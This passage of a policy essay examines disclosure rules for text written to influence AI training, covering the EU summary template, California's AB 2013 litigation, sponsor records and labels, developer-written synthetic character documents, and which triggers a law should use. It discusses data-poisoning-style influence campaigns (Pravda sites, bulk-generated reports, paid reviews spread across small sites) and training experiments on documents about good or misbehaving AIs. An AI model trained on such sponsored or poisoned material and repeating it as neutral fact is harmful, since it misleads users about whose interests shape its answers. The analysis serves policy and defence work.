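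Under the law's preamble, the summary should be comprehensive in scope "instead of technically detailed" and should help people enforce their rights, above all copyright. The most specific requirement in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is that developers list the top 10% of the domain names they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.

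Compliance began slowly. Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries in January 2026 and found five, none from a major developer, although several major developers had released updated models since the template appeared. To assess those five, they drew up 242 quality measures, 46 of them on crawled data.

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to generative AI systems available to the state's residents. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites, covering 12 topics, according to the district court's description in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). These topics include the datasets' sources or owners and whether the developer used synthetic data. Unlike the EU's template, the law doesn't require a list of domain names.

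Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block California's training data law. xAI argued that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to the complaint quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also objected that the law is vague, takes its property without compensation and compels it to speak. On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

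The case continues in the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported that xAI called the judge's decision "flawed from top to bottom". In July CAIDP, a digital policy group that supports the law, wrote in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that it expected a ruling by the end of the year and that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply.

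The outcome matters for any later duty to disclose sponsors. California's attorney general argues that the law regulates only commercial speech, because it gives consumers facts that help them choose between models (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). If the appeals court agrees, a state could probably also require developers to report how many documents in a corpus declared a sponsor. The Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, supports the law on wider grounds, arguing that people need such information "as both consumers and citizens" (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)). This argument describes the harm from the Hanover Institute's reports better than California's does, but it is further from ordinary commercial disclosure.

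### Would these summaries expose a sponsor?

California's summary probably wouldn't distinguish the Hanover Institute from an amateur's gardening blog, because a developer could plausibly describe both as publicly available web pages.

The EU's list of domain names is more promising. The Hanover Institute published far more text than most websites contain, so if a developer crawled all of it, the site might well be among the top 10%. The largest Pravda sites might be too. A researcher could then compare the list with the American register of foreign agents or a published list of propaganda sites, without having to get a model to reproduce any text.

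But the list gives names, not sponsors, and it could have millions of entries. A researcher could learn something from it about sites that others had already investigated, but very little about the rest. The 500 mattress reviews would probably not appear if the agency had spread them across small sites. A researcher also couldn't use the list to recognise copies of state media on other people's websites.

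The template may have another gap, because it treats public datasets separately from pages that the developer crawled itself. A developer that took its pages from Common Crawl might report only the archive's name, not the sites in it. The European Commission calls its template a "common minimal baseline", so it could ask for more in a later version. A column for known government ownership would be a modest addition, at least for the larger sites, but a column for sponsors would stay mostly empty until sponsors had to label their pages.

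### Keeping a record of each document

Developers could keep a short record for every document in a corpus, listing its address, crawl date and any declared sponsor. At 200 bytes each, records for the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's pretraining would take up 630 gigabytes. That fits on one ordinary hard drive, so storage would cost almost nothing. Developers would also have to change their software to keep the records attached to the documents, which is real work but only needs to be done once.

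Finding out who paid for pages that carry no disclosure would take far more work. At one minute per document, reviewing Olmo 3's web pages would take about 29,000 person-years. A workable duty would therefore require developers to record any disclosure on a page, and to write "unknown" if there is none. They shouldn't be liable for a sponsor's lie unless they knew of it or ignored clear evidence.

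Even a record that mostly contains addresses would help an investigator. Suppose a regulator obtains the agency's list of 500 mattress reviews. With the records, the developer could check within hours how many of the reviews it had used and leave them out of its next model, rather than search billions of documents for text, some of which may have changed in processing. The duty could also fall on whoever builds a public corpus, so that one set of records would serve every developer who uses the corpus.

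Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to this duty than to AB 2013, because the records could stay private until an auditor or regulator asked for them. xAI told the district court that AB 2013 would "gut the AI industry", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). A confidential record of declared sponsors seems unlikely to do that, since it wouldn't reveal to competitors which data made the model good.

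Developers also have a security reason to keep some of the detail private. An agency that knew which small sites had passed a developer's filters would know where to place its next 500 reviews. Publishing totals and the names of sponsors that appear often would give the public most of the benefit without revealing those sites.

A duty to honour labels should forbid developers from removing a sponsor's name from a page while keeping the praise it labels. The same rule would apply when a developer has a model rewrite the page. Developers should remain free to decide whether to train on labelled pages, but requiring them to delete those pages would punish sponsors who disclose honestly.

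### Who decides which sources to screen?

Covert networks won't label their content, so developers can deal with them only by finding their sites and excluding them from training data. Some developers already do this voluntarily. Making it a legal duty raises the question of who decides which sites to exclude.

If the government chooses which sources to exclude from training data, it decides which publications models may learn from. American courts would probably object, and a government could add its critics to the list. If developers choose, a handful of companies decide which speech counts as propaganda, and some cases, such as Voice of America, are hard. A list limited to networks that deliberately hide their operator would avoid many of these disputes, because investigators can document concealment. But it would leave out RT, which doesn't hide that it is Russian.

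American developers may face a legal risk if they screen training data without disclosing it, because the FTC's proposed policy statement is aimed at undisclosed steering. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) lists changes made in response to political or public pressure among the conduct that worries the agency. A developer that dropped Pravda sites because journalists had criticised the company might have a good reason, but someone who disliked the decision could describe it as giving in to public pressure. The obvious protection would be to publish the screening criteria and an appeals procedure. A line in the terms of service would not be enough, because the FTC wants disclosures to be prominent enough to change what users expect.

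The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". That objection also applies to an official list of unreliable sources, but much less to a duty to report that a page names Israel as its sponsor, because nobody has to decide whether the page is right.

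### Telling the user

The case for a duty on developers is strongest in retrieval. When a chatbot fetches a page and bases an answer on it, its software has the page, the address and any label on it. The chatbot can easily pass this information on to the user, and some already do, as Drop Site's test of Clock Tower X's pages showed.

A rule could require the chatbot to name a declared sponsor next to any claim it takes from a sponsored page. For the mattress company, the chatbot might say that the mattress was rated highly in a review the manufacturer paid for. The developer would not need to judge whether the review was fair, because it would only be repeating the publisher's own disclosure. The rule should also cover sponsors listed in an official register, such as the one for foreign agents.

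Such a rule goes further than the search engine precedent, because the developer would have to disclose payments it never received. The justification is that only the developer can inform users as they read the chatbot's answer. A search engine sends people to the page, where they may see the label, but a chatbot often makes that visit unnecessary and so takes on some of the publisher's role.

The rule would miss paid pages without labels and, like labels for human readers, could make those pages look better by comparison. Developers could reduce this risk by telling users that a page without a notice may still be paid for, although people may ignore warnings they see often. The better remedy is to penalise sponsors who conceal their payments.

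No equivalent rule is available for training, because developers can't yet reliably trace an answer to the documents that shaped it. Duties have to apply to the training corpus instead, where a regulator can check whether a developer kept the records and left the labels intact.

### When the developer writes the documents

Developers also write text to influence their own models. They generate synthetic documents, such as stories or articles about an AI with a certain character, and train a model on them so that it will behave like that AI. This fits the definition of text aimed at AI training better than most of what outsiders write, because the purpose is certain and the developer doesn't depend on a crawler finding the page. The developer can also add as many documents as it likes. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, documents about well-behaved AIs changed a model's answers even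 after post-training.

Anthropic discloses the practice in general terms. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants the model to have, and mentions that training includes synthetic stories and documents about Claude. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's training and testing published the following month, lists synthetic data generated at Anthropic among the training sources. Readers can learn that such documents exist and roughly what they are for, but they can't read the full collection. OpenAI publishes its aims in the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Outsiders can use it to compare a model's behaviour with the company's intentions, but it doesn't record the documents used to train that behaviour.

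This is about as much as Silverbook disclosed about the AI novels, and more than Piro disclosed about its AI audience. The legal requirements add little. The EU's template has a section on synthetic data, and California's AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether they used it but makes explaining its purpose optional. A company could comply by reporting that it used synthetic data, without saying whether the documents taught the model arithmetic or to admire the company.

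Most character training may not need a prominent label, because users expect a company to shape its own product, just as television viewers expect an advertiser to pay the film star who praises its food. Few users would feel deceived to learn that a developer had written stories to make its chatbot patient or honest.

They might feel differently if the developer had generated 100,000 articles arguing against a bill that would regulate it, or praising its safety record over a competitor's. A user who asked the chatbot about the bill would get an interested party's opinion presented as a neutral summary. The influence would come from the company whose name is on the product, but people don't necessarily expect that company to have trained in a view on that subject.

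The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) could cover this case. Under the proposal, a company may avoid deception by being truthful about its model's aims, as long as it makes clear where those differ from what users would expect. Sayyed, who disputes other parts of the proposal, agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know about such differences. A disclosure rule could also avoid much of the EFF's objection, because a regulator would compare the documents with the company's description of them and would not have to decide whether the bill was a good idea.

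A developer could publish the purpose and approximate size of each large set of documents meant to shape a model's opinions or character, the stage of training that used it, and some examples. The developer should state separately whether any of the documents promote its own products or political interests. Auditors could read the unpublished documents in confidence. Publishing every document would be more open, but crawlers would copy the collection, and one company's character training would end up in its competitors' models. Developers who did publish everything should label the documents for the same reason as anyone else.

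A developer would find it much harder than the mattress company to claim ignorance, because it knows who wrote the documents and why, and knows for certain that the model trained on them.

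## Which texts should a disclosure duty cover?

A regulator usually has to infer a web page's purpose and funding from outside, unlike a developer that writes its own training documents. A disclosure law therefore needs a trigger, a fact about a text that determines whether it must carry a label. The five main candidates are that the writer meant to influence a model, that someone paid for the text, that its sponsor is hidden, that a government or political body is behind it, and that someone produced it in bulk. A hidden sponsor is the best trigger, though it would miss some texts that should be labeled.

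### Intent to influence a model

Intent is the obvious trigger for a disclosure duty, because it defines text aimed at AI training. A contract can prove intent, as Clock Tower X's did, and so can emails or an agency's sales pitch, but the page itself rarely can. 404 Media counted the Hanover Institute's guide file for AI systems as evidence that its articles were written for language models. But such files are meant to make a site easier for AI to read, which an honest business might also want.

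If a disclosure duty depends on intent, it will be easiest to apply to people who announce their intent, and most of them are harmless. It might miss a marketing agency that kept quiet about its aims. Tyler Cowen has blogged about unremarkable periods of his childhood so that future AIs can write a good biography of him, according to an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Joshua Rothman on the future of reading* (2025). Gwern, in *You Should Write More Online*, describes publishing source code with plenty of explanation and examples so that models will become more useful to him. Goedecke writes a lot partly to get a "foothold in the training data". All three would have to label this writing.

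A disclosure duty triggered by intent also misses accidental influence, such as the effect Tice and colleagues found from ordinary discussion of AI on the web. Shane, Saltz and Leibowicz, in *There are lots of ways to label AI content*, ask whether labels should depend on an intent to deceive or on the content's potential to influence people. A test of potential influence would cover accidental effects but would be very hard to apply to training, because even AI developers can't reliably predict how a set of documents will affect a model.

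In March 2026 OpenAI trained a model similar to its o4-mini on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, and a second copy on the same number about misbehaving ones. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the first copy did better on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. On more realistic tests the two were mostly hard to tell apart, and on one benchmark the copy trained on misbehaving AIs behaved better. Anthropic, by contrast, reported that stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution improved behaviour even on tests very unlike the training documents. If two leading developers get such different results from similar material, a blogger can't reasonably be expected to know whether an essay will influence a model.

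### Payment and hidden sponsors

Payment is easier to prove than intent because it leaves invoices, but a rule triggered by any payment would cover almost everyone who writes for a living, including staff reporters and salaried scholars. A workable rule would count only payment for a particular text by someone with a stake in what it says, which is close to Wikipedia's rule for paid editors. Silverbook's $5,000 grant would be borderline, since the funder was paying for that specific project but had nothing to sell.

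A disclosure duty triggered by payment would miss unpaid campaigners. It might also miss the mattress company from the earlier example if its own marketing staff wrote the 500 reviews on their ordinary salaries. To close the second gap, the duty would have to cover text that a sponsor directs as well as text it pays for.

*Position* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an even narrower version for chatbots that retrieve pages. The chatbot would show a commercial label only when one of its sources carries a clear sign of payment, such as a rel="sponsored" attribute, an affiliate tracking code or structured data about funding. This would produce few false labels, but it would miss sponsored texts without such a sign, which could include the 500 mattress reviews.

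Some paid text doesn't need a label. In an example from Wen and colleagues, a chair maker hires an optimisation firm to get its products into ChatGPT's answers. Suppose the firm only clarifies the facts on the chair maker's own website and adds genuine citations. Anyone who sees the web address knows whose claims they are reading, so a notice that the chair maker paid for the page would add nothing.

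A hidden-sponsor trigger would not cover that page. It would apply only when someone with a stake in the text paid for it or directed it, and the text doesn't make this clear. Anyone can see that a notice is missing, but an investigator would have to prove the tie to the sponsor. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* describes a case that fits this trigger. It found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid to promote articles favourable to the AI industry, mostly without saying so. That the payments are only probable shows how hard the tie can be to prove. As far as anyone knows, the posts were aimed at people, but models may train on the articles they promoted.

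The same trigger would cover a Russia-linked operation that used ChatGPT to build a research institute with papers and an index. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the institute listed real experts who had never agreed to appear. Listing them is worse than omitting the sponsor because it gives readers a false reason to trust the text.

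Some people have good reasons to hide a funder. Exiled journalists, for example, may have donors who would face arrest at home, so a law would need an exception for them, perhaps with a confidential filing. Gwern would not need the exception, because a pseudonym hides an author rather than a sponsor. A duty that applied only to texts with hidden sponsors would still miss volunteers who publish large amounts of text without a sponsor. The law would also need to define "hidden" clearly, because the Hanover Institute would already comply if a line at the foot of the page counted as disclosure.

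### Governments and political groups

Regulators can use registers, ownership records and the work of investigators who trace covert networks to identify texts written for a state or political client. A disclosure duty for such texts would also cover public broadcasters, government weather services and perhaps scholars at state universities. Most of them already identify themselves, so wrongly including them would do little harm. The duty would be more dangerous for activists, because officials could accuse them of working for a foreign power.

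This trigger would not cover the mattress company and would be hard to apply to domestic lobbying. One post in Model Republic's investigation did disclose that it was an advert and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. A rule limited to governments, parties and candidates would not cover such a group, and extending it to every organisation that wants to change public policy would also cover charities, trade unions and churches.

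### Bulk production

Volume is the easiest of the five to measure, because anyone with a web crawl can count pages. According to *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026), the Hanover Institute published 73 reports on 12 and 13 August alone. Large volumes are also cheap to produce. In his grant application, Silverbook estimated that generating a 100,000-word book costs a few dollars, and that about $7,000 could double the amount of fiction on the internet in which AI behaves well. The second estimate depends on his guess that only about 300 million words of such fiction exist, but even if the true figure is ten times higher, a moderately rich person could afford to double it.

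A volume threshold would catch news agencies and online shops, which publish thousands of pages for ordinary reasons. It would miss a single paid article on a subject that nobody else covers, which may influence a chatbot more than a thousand articles on a popular one. The mattress company could also stay below any limit by spreading its reviews across 500 sites with nominally different owners.

Some authors would base the duty on how a text was made instead of how much of it there is. Fisher (2024), in *Something AI Should Tell You*, concludes that public platforms should enforce a duty to label all synthetic content, which he defines as any media that generative AI produces, including text. This duty would cover the Hanover Institute's reports and Silverbook's novels, but not a paid review that the tester wrote by hand. The law could also require a label to name the company that provided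 the model, as *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) suggests, but neither label would name the sponsor.

### The same six writers under each trigger

There seems to be no published comparison of these five triggers, so the entries in the table are judgments based on the facts of each case. "Payment" means money for a particular text from someone with a stake in it. The reviewer is one of the mattress company's testers and doesn't mention the payment. The registered agent is Clock Tower X, the covert network is Pravda, and the campaigner is Silverbook. The scholar has a university salary and no other funding, and the developer's own staff generate its training documents.

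| Writer | Intent | Payment | Hidden sponsor | State or political client | Bulk production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid product reviewer | Only if someone can prove that the client wanted to influence models | Yes | Yes | No | No for one review; possibly for all 500 |
| Registered foreign agent | Yes; the contract mentions chatbots | Yes | Depends on whether a notice at the foot of the page is enough | Yes | Probably |
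| Covert state network | Probably, but hard to prove | Unknown | Yes, if investigators can identify the sponsor | Yes, if investigators can prove the link | Yes |
| Scholar | Yes, by the scholar's own account | No | No | No, unless a state university counts | No |
| Campaigner | Yes, by his own account | Borderline, because of the grant | No; he named the funder | No | Yes |
| Developer | Yes | No, unless staff salaries count | No outside sponsor | No | Yes |

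A test based on intent most clearly covers people who have already admitted they want to influence AI training, and least clearly covers the covert Pravda network. A test based on bulk production would group Silverbook with Pravda but miss an individual paid reviewer. A test based on whether the sponsor is hidden comes closest to separating cases where readers lack an important fact from cases where the writer has volunteered it. Whether that test covers Clock Tower X depends on whether lawmakers require the sponsor's name near the start of the text.

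The developer needs a separate disclosure duty, because a rule about what readers can see on a web page doesn't fit documents that may never appear on one. Volume is still useful for deciding whom to investigate first, even if bulk publishing is lawful.

### Why some would cover more

The best argument for a broad duty is that people can't discount an influence they don't know about. GDI does not object in principle to a chatbot citing a hostile state's website if the chatbot identifies the source and gives context, but it considers the risk much greater when the context is missing. The same argument could apply to an unpaid campaign. A user who asks whether AI is dangerous might want to know that someone generated thousands of novels to influence the answer, even though nobody stood to profit.

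Wen and colleagues consider the objection that labels on chatbots' answers would be unreliable. They reply that the risk of errors justifies labelling only clear cases, but doesn't justify leaving commercial influence invisible. They go further in their advice to platforms, asking for explicit attribution wherever "optimization is present". Read literally, that would include the chair maker's improved website and perhaps Gwern's carefully explained code.

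Good causes also use the same methods as bad ones. "Dilution of pollution is our solution", wrote Aaron Silverbook in a progress report on his novels, and the Pravda network's operator could describe its own work in the same words. Wen and colleagues make a similar point about commercial optimisation, where honest and dishonest firms both want to appear in as many answers as possible but differ in whether they will fabricate evidence to do so. Applying the duty to everyone would avoid the need for an official to decide which causes were good enough to exempt.

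Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, likes the idea of moving AI towards his values but worries that a liberal shouldn't impose some of those values on other people. He describes meeting someone with good connections at major AI companies who planned to train models on hundreds of great books and invited him to suggest additions. Alexander couldn't think of one he would recommend without reservation. He doesn't call for labels, but his story supports some openness about such projects, since very few people get that invitation.

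### What a broad duty would cost

Almost everything people publish may now influence a model. Cowen, in *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*, tells readers that they are writers if they have ever posted on social media, and that AIs are already reading their words. He extends the title's advice to business meetings where an AI takes notes. Anyone who follows this advice will always be writing partly for models. If every such text carried a label, the label would no longer help anyone tell an advert from a diary.

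A narrower duty based on intent would be easy to avoid. Cowen's column ends by asking any AI that reads it what it thinks. Without that line and a few others like it, nothing in his writing would show that he had models in mind. A company could claim that it wrote for its human customers, so the rule would mainly affect writers who state their intent or carelessly reveal it.

A broad duty could also discourage people from writing. Gwern acknowledges that models can already identify anonymous authors by their style, and complains that cautious people are "going dark" as a result. Having to declare their motives would give them another reason to stop. Wen and colleagues also discuss the concern that labels reduce trust whether or not the text is true, so a scholar's accurate essay might lose readers because of its label. If developers filtered out labelled pages, models would lose that essay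 too, along with well-documented code that makes them more useful, but would still train on text from writers who hid their intentions.

These burdens would be easier to accept if individual writers had much influence, but several writers doubt that they do. Alexander expects AI companies' later training to settle sensitive questions such as religion. Even if it didn't, he thinks his essay would be "a drop in the ocean", and only people who published thousands of texts, as Silverbook did, would matter. Goedecke wants models to pass on his ideas but thinks writing to shape their personalities is pointless. *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, in The American Scholar, quotes the alignment researcher Adam Scholl as saying that if future AIs can reason their way past their training data, writers would have a "rather uninspiring amount of influence".

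Gwern is more optimistic. In an interview quoted by The American Scholar, he compares writing online to voting on the future of AI, and says that people who don't write are "kind of abdicating". Neither he nor Cowen discusses labels in these pieces, but his comparison suggests a limit on disclosure duties. Democracies keep individual ballots secret and often require campaigns to disclose their large donors, because large donors can buy influence that ordinary voters don't have. By the same reasoning, Gwern could keep writing for models without a label, but a company that bought 500 reviews would have to put its name on them.

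The comparison fails for an unpaid campaigner who publishes thousands of essays under invented names, because this person has no donor but in effect casts thousands of votes. That case needs a separate ban on invented authors. The ban would not apply to Silverbook's novels, because he has said openly that they all come from one project.
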